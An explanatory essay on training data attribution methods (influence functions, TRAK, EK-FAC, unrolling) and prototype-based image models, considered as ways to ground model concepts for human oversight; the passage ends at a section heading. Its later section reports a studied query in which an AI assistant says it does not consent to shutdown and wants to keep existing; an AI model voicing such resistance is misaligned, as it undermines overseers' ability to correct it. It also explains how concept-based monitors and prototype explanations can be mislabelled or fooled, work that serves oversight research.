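# Using training data attribution to ground language model concepts for oversight

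## What image prototypes let a person check, and what language models lack

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Its training examples are documents, and it learns nearly everything it can do from them. Attribution methods rank these documents by their estimated contribution to the behaviour. Developers can use the rankings to clean their data. They might also use them for oversight, which means checking that a model behaves safely and intervening when it does not.

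Researchers call a property like "harmful advice" a concept if a language model represents it internally and a person can name it. Overseers often have to work with these names. Researchers can pick out a component of the model and label it "harmful advice", and a developer can then set an alarm that goes off whenever the component is active. But the label is a guess that somebody made after looking at some examples. The component may actually respond to medical vocabulary, an urgent tone, or texts that warn people against dangerous advice. The alarm would then go off for harmless answers and miss harmful ones, and an overseer couldn't tell this from the label.

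Some image classifiers tie each concept to pictures. A person can look at the pictures, decide whether they fit the concept's name, and correct the model if they don't. This is example grounding, which means giving a concept its meaning through concrete examples that a person can inspect, check and act on. We first look at how much the pictures help, then ask whether training documents could do the same for a language model.

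### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) splits a classifier in two. A first network, g, maps the input to a list of concept scores, and a second function, f, makes the prediction from those scores alone. In one task, the input is a knee x-ray, the ten concepts are clinical findings such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and the prediction is the severity of arthritis. The training data include human labels for both the concepts and the final answer. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that score, and f recomputes the severity grade from the corrected list.

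Their other task was bird identification on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that has become the standard test for such models. With 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, the bottleneck models got about 3% of the concept labels wrong. But Koh and colleagues noted in a footnote that a model that relies on a spurious correlation can still score well if the test images share the quirks of the training images, so the low error rate doesn't prove that "black wing" means black wing.

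The bird data make this especially easy. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow is labelled as black-winged, even when the wings are out of the frame. A network that recognises the species can therefore get every concept label right without using the wing.

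Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network that followed the visible evidence would therefore score about 82%, far below the near-perfect figures in the literature. The best classifier they trained to predict the species from the per-photograph annotations alone reached 37.5% accuracy, against more than 70% for widely used concept models. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because the annotations are noisy and photographs contain detail that yes-or-no annotations leave out. But when the researchers restricted a network to small image patches, so that they could trace each score to a place in the picture, its scores for wing, body and tail concepts relied on the head.

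Earlier work had found signs of this. Heat maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) show a wing concept responding to the entire bird, although such heat maps may be ill-suited to these models. According to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), concept models can depend on features outside a concept's region even when the data contain no shortcut.

A mislabeled score also undermines an overseer's corrections. Suppose the "curved beak" score really tracks the species. Training has then fitted the final layer to use that score as evidence about the species, so a person who changes it after inspecting the beak is changing something other than a measure of beak shape. Saralajew and colleagues infer this from the design and did not test corrections directly, but it is hard to see how the inference could be wrong.

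### From "this looks like that" to a table of concepts

To check a concept, a person needs to see what the model compares its input with. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that works entirely by comparing new inputs with prototypes, which are learned reference points tied to real training examples.

ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, roughly one for each region of the picture. Each species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. For every prototype, the model computes the squared distance d² to each vector in the grid and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. It keeps the highest score, which is large if some region lies very close to the prototype and near zero if none does. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores. In one photograph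 of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scores 3.954 and the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447.

During the first stage of training, the prototypes are free vectors that don't correspond to any picture. The procedure then replaces each one with the nearest vector from a real training photograph of the same species, a step that Chen and colleagues call projection. Each prototype is now the network's encoding of a particular patch of a photograph, and a person can look at that patch. The explanation takes the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of that other bird".

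ProtoPNet, however, has no named concepts. Its prototypes belong to species, and a person who sees a patch of wing must guess which of its features mattered. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, points out that the match does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it.

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combined the two designs, so that prototypes explain concepts and concepts explain predictions. Their model goes from image to answer as follows:

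1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts and masks everything else. For a face, the parts are the skin, the hair, the lips and the nose.
2. An encoder turns each part into a vector z. A selector compares z with the vector e of every prototype and gives prototype j the weight exp(sim(z, e_j)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all prototypes. The weights therefore add up to one.
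3. Each prototype has a probability for every concept. The part takes over these probabilities in proportion to the weights, and a concept counts as present if the weighted total exceeds one half.
4. A final network computes the prediction from these yes-or-no concepts alone.

Because the concepts in step 3 depend on the prototypes, a concept alignment table can list them all. Each row shows one prototype's picture and its active concepts. The table in effect defines each concept. If "red" appears in exactly two rows, then "red" holds if and only if some part of the image looks like the first picture or the second. In the published table for faces, the rows for brown hair show different hairstyles, so a reader can tell that the style does not matter to the concept.

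The "if and only if" is a simplification. The weights always add up to one, so the selector has to assign every part to some row, even a part that resembles nothing in the table. When the weight is spread over several rows, a weighted vote determines the concept, rather than a resemblance to any single row.

Two precautions make the pictures reflect what the model computes with. The model decodes each prototype into an image, encodes that image again and uses only the re-encoded vector, so the prototype cannot carry information that is missing from its picture. Halfway through training, the procedure replaces each learned prototype with the most similar image part in the training set and freezes it, so a person afterwards inspects a piece of an actual training image.

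A person who disagrees with the table can change the concepts in a row, delete a row, or add a row with a new picture. An invented table with one mistake shows how these edits differ.

| Prototype | Picture | Active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a red cube | red, cube |
| 2 | a blue sphere | blue, sphere |
| 3 | a blue cylinder | red, cylinder |

Anyone can see that row 3 is wrong. Suppose a new image contains a blue cylinder, and the selector gives the three rows weights of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. If each active concept has probability one, "red" gets 0.02 + 0.90 = 0.92, and the model predicts a red cylinder. Changing "red" to "blue" in row 3 lowers "red" to 0.02 and raises "blue" to 0.98, which corrects the prediction for this image and every other image that matches the row.

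Deleting row 3 is cruder. The remaining weights rescale to 0.2 and 0.8, so the model now gets the colour right but predicts a sphere, because it has no cylinder left to compare with. Adding a picture of another blue cylinder restores the shape, but the trained network assigns the new row's concepts and may well repeat the old mistake. The person would then have to correct that row too.

Colamonaco and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on pairs of coloured handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and the task is to add them. In the training data they relabelled 3s as 1s and 4s as 8s, each with 30% probability, and some of the resulting prototypes paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting the concepts assigned to those prototypes raised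 it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Neither repair is possible in a standard concept bottleneck model, because it has no table of prototypes to edit.

The prototype model loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On digits with clean labels, it reached 99.2% on concepts and 99.7% on the sums, against 99.2% and 99.6% for the ordinary model. On photographs of celebrities' faces, it reached 78.5% on concepts and 83.0% on the final task, against 81.3% and 84.0%. Correcting a single prediction can also fix more than in the older design, because when a person marks one concept as wrong, the model can rule out every prototype that implies it, which may fix other concepts too. This helped on digits and birds, but did slightly worse than ordinary corrections on faces, where the concepts depend less on each other.

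The repair result matters most for oversight, but the test was very easy. The researchers planted the errors themselves, anyone can read a digit, and the table had 30 rows. The table for faces has 120 rows and the one for birds has 350, and Colamonaco and colleagues did not test whether people would spot a bad row among that many. On the bird photographs, the model also uses no segmentation and treats the whole photograph as a single part, as Saralajew and colleagues note. A row can therefore correctly show a complete bird next to the words "striped wing" even though the match depends on the head.

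### Similar to the model, similar to a person

A prototype explanation relies on one image patch looking like another, but the model measures that likeness as a distance between vectors. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that the explanation works only if ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They then produced counterexamples in both directions.

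In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that showed a bird's head. They then searched for faint noise, at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, that would make the prototype match a different part of the photograph when added to it. The classification stayed correct, but the explanation now matched the prototype's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before. On a random sample of 200 photographs, an attack on the five best-matching prototypes changed where at least one of them matched in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93.0% for another.

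The second experiment involved no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. They then tested the trained network on photographs of those species with and without compression. Similarity scores dropped sharply when the compression was missing. Accuracy was 80 to 82% when the test photographs had the same compression as the training set, but only 45 to 50% on the uncompressed test set. The network had come to rely on compression traces, but its prototypes still showed heads and wings. This seems the more worrying of the two results, since mixed image sources are common and a careful person looking at the prototypes would have found nothing wrong.

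Hoffmann and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on perturbed images cut the success rate of the noise attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. Randomly compressing the training images worked much better against the JPEG problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs recovered to between 76 and 78%, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not fully stable. This second remedy is easy to apply, but someone has to suspect compression first.

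Later work has mostly strengthened the objection. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, and the model still identified birds with 85% accuracy. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argued separately that the few prototypes shown may not determine the decision. In their example, a photograph is classified as a royal penguin because a "royal beak" prototype has the highest score, 8. A second photograph can have the same top score but be classified as an emperor penguin, because two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7. For birds, guaranteeing a ProtoPNet's prediction took an average of about 239 of the highest-scoring prototypes, whereas a normal explanation shows about ten. Ten were usually enough only for handwritten digits.

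Researchers have responded by measuring the gap between model similarity and human similarity. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced a consistency score, which measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part across different images, and a stability score, which measures whether it stays there when the image is perturbed. Both require photographs with marked body parts. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a newer prototype model, reports these scores for only one of its five data sets because the other four lack the markings. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) compares inputs with prototypes using automatic measures that approximate human perception, because asking people was not feasible. Elhadri and colleagues still list the gap as unresolved.

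Prototype-Grounded Concept Models have the same problem, because they also match by comparing vectors from a learned encoder. Their training does reward prototypes that resemble the image part pixel by pixel, and masking guarantees that nothing outside the part can influence the match. But Colamonaco and colleagues did not try the noise or compression experiments on it.

### What a language model has instead

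Apart from some experimental designs with built-in prototypes, language models have no layer that compares the input with stored examples, and they are trained without concept labels. Text also has no obvious counterpart to a masked image part. Only 2 of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues deal with text.

A language model does have a training history. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. In next-word prediction, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of examples and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Harmful behavior can come from either of the two stages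 of training. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous and varied collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions.

The model also has activations, the vectors its layers compute while it processes a text. Researchers look for concepts in these activations. A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, and the concept is active to the extent that the current activation points in that direction.

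There are several ways to find a direction. One is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labelled texts, for instance to separate harmful advice from harmless advice. The probe's weights are a direction. Another is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. A third is to use a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels for training. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few active features out of a very large number. Many of these features correspond to things a person can name. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active.

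Each method can produce wrong labels. If all the harmful texts in a probe's training set are about medicine, the probe may have learned to detect medicine instead of harm, just as the bird classifiers detected the species. There may also be no single direction that represents the concept. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird classifier and got 9.3% of concept labels wrong, about three times the error of the models they had trained on the concepts. A sparse autoencoder feature is named after the handful of texts that activate it most strongly, so the name may not fit the thousands of texts that activate it moderately.

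Reading the texts that most activate a concept is standard practice and the closest equivalent to looking at its prototypes. These activating examples show what the finished model responds to, but not where the response came from. Finding its origin requires causal examples, meaning training examples without which the model would have represented or used the concept differently.

The two sets can differ greatly. A text written after the model was trained can activate "harmful advice" more strongly than anything in the training data, though it had no influence on the model. A poison-control page full of warnings may also activate the concept strongly, even if the model learned to give dangerous advice from forum posts that activate it less. If the training data contain a thousand near-copies of one text, all of them may rank at the top for activation, yet leaving out any single copy would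 barely change the model.

This distinction is easy to miss in image models, because the prototype is a training image and the model uses it in every prediction. But the prototype is only the nearest match to a vector that the training procedure had already found, and the encoder that computes the match learned from all the images. This matters little in practice, because editing the table still changes the predictions. A language model has no such table. An overseer who wants to use examples to change what "harmful advice" does needs examples that shaped the model, and training data attribution is the task of finding them.

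### Four tests for example grounding

The image models suggest what to ask of training documents that somebody presents as the grounding of a concept.

1. **The examples really drive the model.** Documents that merely resemble the concept do not count. If the developer trained the model again without them, the concept or the behaviour should change, and by more than it would after removing equally relevant documents that an ordinary text search had found. The car patches in the bird classifier fail a test of this kind, because the accuracy hardly depended on what the pictures showed.

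2. **A person can read them.** A patch of wing takes a second to look at. A document may run to thousands of words, of which one sentence mattered, and whether people can recognise the common thread in twenty such documents is a matter for experiments with human readers.

3. **They reveal a wrong label.** If the component named "harmful advice" in fact tracks medical vocabulary, the documents should make a reader doubt the name. This is harder than illustrating a correct label. Hoffmann and colleagues exposed the reliance on compression traces by comparing scores with and without compression, and Saralajew and colleagues caught the head standing in for the wing by checking scores against marked body parts. Pictures of prototypes alone would probably have given neither away, though nobody in these studies tested that on people. The errors that Colamonaco and colleagues repaired were as plain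 as a 3 with the name "1".

4. **Changing them changes the behaviour.** A person who removes or rewrites the documents should get the correction that she wanted, without breaking something else, as deleting the only cylinder did in the invented table. Documents can pass the first test and fail here, for example if their effect is real but small, or if other documents teach the same thing once they are gone. In the prototype models an edit takes effect at once. In a language model it means more training, and at the scale of pretraining hardly anyone can afford to try it twice.

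## How an influence score is computed

The most direct way to measure what a document contributed is to retrain the model without it. A developer trains on all N documents and measures a query, the behaviour she wants to trace, such as the probability of a particular harmful answer. She then retrains without one document and measures the query again. The difference is that document's leave-one-out effect. Nobody can measure this effect for every document in a large language model's pretraining corpus, because each document needs its own training run and the corpus can hold hundreds of millions of them.

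An influence function estimates the same difference from a single trained model, using gradients and the curvature of the training loss. The number it assigns to a document is that document's influence score. The statistician Frank Hampel developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017.

### Reweighting one document

Removal is all or nothing, and calculus needs something that can change gradually. The derivation therefore works with the document's weight in training.

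1. Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on document i. At the minimum, the gradient ∇J(θ) is zero.
2. Now give document m an extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ). Setting ε = 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the document. Setting ε = −1/N cancels its term, which amounts to removing it.
3. The best θ now depends on ε, and the gradient at the new minimum must again be zero: ∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature.
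4. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ).
5. The query is a number f(θ) that depends on the parameters. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

   score = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ).

To predict what removal does to the query, multiply the score by −1/N.

The three factors are easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, ∇L(z_m, θ), describes how the document's loss changes with each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters there would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, and large where the loss is nearly flat. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, equal gradients produce changes that differ by a factor of 10,000. The query gradient, ∇f(θ), then measures how much the parameter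 change affects the behaviour in question. A document can therefore have a large effect on the model but a score near zero, if it changes only parameters that the query doesn't depend on.

Papers use different sign conventions, which causes confusion. With the formula above, a positive score means that giving the document more weight raises f. If f is the log-probability of a harmful answer, the documents that most promoted the answer have the highest scores. If f is the loss on that answer, the same documents have the most negative scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) uses the loss but drops the minus sign, so its score describes the effect of removing a document, and documents that support the answer have positive scores again.

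### A worked example

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ estimates the mean of the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and the average loss is lowest at θ = 3. The query is the loss on a new number, 5, and at θ = 3 this loss is ½(3 − 5)² = 2.

The training gradient for the 6 is θ − 6 = −3, and the query gradient is θ − 5 = −2. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1 and the score is −(−2)(1)(−3) = −6. The score is negative because more weight on the 6 pulls the estimate towards 5, which lowers the query loss. Removing the 6 means ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that the query loss rises by 2, from 2 to 4.

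Retraining on 1 and 2 gives θ = 1.5 and a query loss of ½(1.5 − 5)² = 6.125. The true increase is 4.125, about twice the prediction.

| Number removed | Score | Predicted query loss | θ after retraining | Actual query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 3.5 | 1.125 |
| 6 | −6 | 4 | 1.5 | 6.125 |

The formula puts the three numbers in the right order but gets their sizes wrong because it treats two curves as straight lines. First, it predicts that θ moves from 3 to 2, but the actual estimate falls faster and faster as the 6 loses weight, and ends at 1.5. Second, it extends the slope of the query loss at θ = 3, but the loss gets steeper as θ falls. Even at θ = 2, the loss would be 4.5, not 4.

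So the formula is accurate only for small changes in weight. If the 6 loses only 1% of its weight, the prediction is 2.0200 and the true value is 2.0201. Removing one document from a large training set is also a small change. With a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, the prediction for removing a single 6 is correct to five decimal places. But if all thousand 6s are removed, the error is as large as it was originally, with a prediction of 4 and a true value of 6.125. Adding up scores is therefore least reliable for removing a group of documents that teach the same thing, which an overseer will often want to do.

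### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Nobody can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it. Most attribution methods differ in what they use in place of the Hessian.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and scores a document by the dot product of the query gradient and the document's training gradient. The score is large if the document and the query push the parameters in similar directions, but it ignores how easily the parameters move. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the omitted curvature correction downweights directions that disturb the model broadly, which brings out influence specific to the query.

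Even a gradient is unwieldy, since it has as many entries as the model has parameters. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to a chosen number of dimensions. This roughly preserves dot products and makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. The method also trains several models on random subsets of the data and combines their scores, so the result describes the training procedure more than any one model. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found that the straight-line approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from the rest. Projecting to too few dimensions can be worse, because the method may then miss the influential examples altogether. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not apply to most neural networks.

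TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), also compresses the gradients. It then estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, one block of parameters at a time, in a single pass over the data. Finally, it scales the results to unit length so that a few documents with huge gradients don't top every list. After this scaling, the scores still rank documents by influence but no longer predict the size of a change.

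K-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its share of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces them with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting both matrices and combining the results gives an inverse for the layer's share of the Hessian. K-FAC assumes that parameters in different layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC, the version that made influence functions practical for large language models, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately. Sindlinger and colleagues left this correction out because it did not clearly improve their results.

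*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that using more data to fit the matrices does not remove the errors caused by K-FAC's assumptions. EK-FAC also handles only certain types of layer, so it misses influence that passes through a language model's attention mechanism. The paper's alternative needs no Hessian. It moves the trained parameters at random, in small steps that favour low training loss and stay close to the starting point, and records the losses on the document and the query at each step. The score is the negative covariance of the two losses. If they rise and fall together, the score is negative, which means that more weight on the document should lower the query loss.

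If we ignore the extra pull towards the starting point in the worked example, θ would scatter around 3 with a variance of 1/3. The predicted rise is the covariance of the losses on 6 and 5, which is then about 2.06, compared with 2 from the classical formula. The difference comes from curvature in the two losses that the classical formula ignores. The method works for any architecture and can relate single words to each other. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". However, the random steps may not explore the neighbourhood properly, and there is no settled theory for how far they should reach, even though the meaning of the score depends partly on that distance.

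### Following the training run

All these methods compute influence from the finished model, so they don't account for when a document appeared in training or whether the developer stopped early. They also can't separate pretraining from fine-tuning, which limits their usefulness for oversight, because a developer usually wants to know which stage a harmful behaviour came from.

Unrolling follows the effect of a document through the training steps. Giving the document slightly less weight at the step where the model sees it changes the parameters a little. Every later step multiplies this change by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and H is the curvature at that step. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the change halves at each step. With a curvature of 0.01, it shrinks by only 0.1% per step, and about 90% of it remains after 100 steps.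 Exact unrolling therefore accounts for the order of the data and the length of training, but it requires going back through every intermediate state of the model.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE, a version that needs less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and average curvature as constant within each. Six saved copies of the model were enough in their experiments. SOURCE can treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments, but it discards a document's exact position within a segment.

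With only one segment, SOURCE approximately reduces to the ordinary influence function, except that the curvature in every direction increases by λ = 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps. For a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ is 0.1. Practitioners had long added such a constant by hand to make the Hessian invertible. In SOURCE, the constant reflects the limited distance that a finite training run can move the parameters along a flat direction.

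*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the gradient through the training run exactly. It works backwards from the query gradient at the end of training. At each step, it adds up the contributions of the document weights in that batch, then carries the query's sensitivity back to the previous state. The REPLAY algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves only a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning the steps between them. The rerun must be identical to the original run, so the order of the data and all other random choices have to be fixed.

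MAGIC uses the whole training history, but its prediction is still a linear approximation. In the worked example, it would also predict 4, because it computes the same slope. Its accuracy is nearly perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom drop a random 1% of the data, and declines as they drop more. MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and under standard procedures it often doesn't. One workaround is to treat the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used before that point.

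Scores are still difficult to compute for long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the gradients through a full training run overflowed for a model with just 86 million parameters, and only windows of 100 steps gave scores that agreed well with retraining. MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass for each query, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for a way to handle many queries together.

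### Objections and replies

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that there is only one. Neither is true of a language model, because developers stop training before the loss settles and many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and if it curves downwards in some direction, the formula moves the parameters the wrong way along it.

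The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian and add damping. The Gauss–Newton Hessian is a simplified version that treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and has no negative curvature. Damping adds a positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then always gives a result, but Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this result estimates a different quantity from the one originally intended.

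In the worked example, setting λ = 1 raises the curvature from 1 to 2, which halves the predicted shift and gives a query loss of 3. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of ½(θ − 3)² for moving θ away from its trained value. Retraining without the 6 but with this penalty moves θ to 2.4 and the query loss to 3.38. The damped formula's result is therefore fairly close to this penalised loss, but far from the 6.125 given by retraining without the penalty.

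Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from fresh random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Second, damping holds the parameters near their old values. Third, if the model hasn't finished training, further training changes the parameters even when no document is removed. The last two parts, the straight-line approximation and the inexact inversion of the Hessian, turned out to be small. They argue that the formula estimates the proximal Bregman response function, which is their name for the result of removing a document while penalising changes to the parameters and to the model's predictions on its training data. For five small image classifiers, the scores' correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with this function and from −0.55 to 0.45 with full retraining.

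On this view, influence functions are accurate, and critics had compared them with the wrong target. Bae and colleagues add that the new, proximal target is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less helpful to an overseer who wants to know whether the model would have given harmful advice if it had never seen certain documents. The proximal target keeps the model close to its trained state, so it can't show whether training without those documents would have produced a very different model.

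Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Leaving out one document among millions changes the model far less than changing the random seed does. Comparing one run with the document to one run without it therefore mostly measures noise, and an attribution method will fail this test however good it is.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) responds to this by changing the goal. A training set determines a distribution of possible models, and the paper argues that attribution should predict how removing a document shifts that distribution. It describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Looking at the whole distribution also reveals influential documents that a comparison of averages would miss. In a small regression task, removing one data point barely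 changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. This could matter a lot for safety, because a document might leave the average model unchanged and still make a harmful one more likely.

They also proved that unrolling converges to the influence function after long enough training, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way and that training settles into a local minimum, which need not be the only one. In a regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The convergence result is a better explanation than the original derivation of why influence functions work at all on neural networks. It is unclear whether the pretraining of a large language model comes near the required conditions.

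Ilyas and Engstrom answer the same objection in the opposite way, by fixing every random choice and asking how this specific model would have turned out with different data. That question is useful to someone investigating a model already in use. A developer who is about to clean the data and retrain will get a new draw from the distribution of possible models, so the question about the distribution is more useful to them.

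### The first scores for large language models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. For most queries, they searched at least 10 million passages from the pretraining data, each 512 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads). They ranked the passages by how much an extra copy in the training data would raise the log-probability of a given answer.

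Their best-known query is an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the training passages with the highest influence scores shared little with the reply except phrases. One was about bishops in colonial America and another about a coalition crisis in Israel. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both shared the query's theme but few of its words.

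Other queries followed the same pattern. For a school arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, a passage about a lawsuit over clips in a lift shaft scored highly in the smallest model, and a passage that counts and averages friendships scored highly in the largest. Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and tested whether the ten English passages that had scored highest for the original also influenced the translations. These passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

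If this holds generally, attribution becomes more useful for grounding concepts as models grow, because the retrieved passages increasingly share meaning and not just vocabulary. But the ranking that Grosse and colleagues show is partly curated. They set aside passages whose influence came from a few tokens, since these often looked irrelevant, and they could not tell whether those passages' high scores were real or errors. The scores also covered only part of each network, excluding the attention layers. The replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model, so the passages can at most explain how a pretrained model learned to produce such a reply.

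No single passage explained a reply. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The influential passages usually came from diverse sources, but for famous quotations the top results contained the quotation itself. For most other behaviour, someone who reads the top ten passages sees only a small sample of what the model learned from.

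Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much training on various sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Sentences that gave the description before the name had high scores, even when heavily reworded. When the name came first, the score dropped sharply, and what remained didn't depend on the description. Order also mattered for translation. A text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin versions had a score of 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. Swapping the order within each pair cut the score to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

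"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" suggests that order affects influence scores because a model processes what it has read in its lower layers and prepares what it will write in its upper layers, so learning a fact in one order updates the wrong parameters for producing it in the other. The paper also warns that influence scores are a local approximation and might miss ways in which a full training run connects the two orders. Either way, a document may state exactly the fact or attitude an overseer is looking for and still rank low because it puts things in a different order from the query.

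Later work computed influence scores at a larger scale. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and scored all candidate documents without first filtering them by keyword. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored fine-tuning examples in four open models. It found that deleting or upweighting the top examples did not reliably have the predicted effect, but rewriting their responses did.

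Researchers still disagree about what influence scores measure. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues as showing that surface features drive influence more than meaning does. That summary fits the study's results for its smallest model and its word-order tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for its largest model. Sindlinger and colleagues ran their own experiments on small and medium GPT-2-type models. These are smaller than any model in the 2023 study, so the experiments can't settle whether meaning really matters more to influence as models grow.

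## Tracing a concept instead of a single output

An influence function needs a query, and the queries so far were particular answers, such as the assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. An overseer usually wants to trace something broader. A model can give harmful advice in thousands of wordings, and each answer contains plenty of text unrelated to the harm. The documents that influenced one such answer may have contributed to its vocabulary, format or harmfulness, and a single ranking doesn't separate these effects.

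### Why one answer retrieves its own wording

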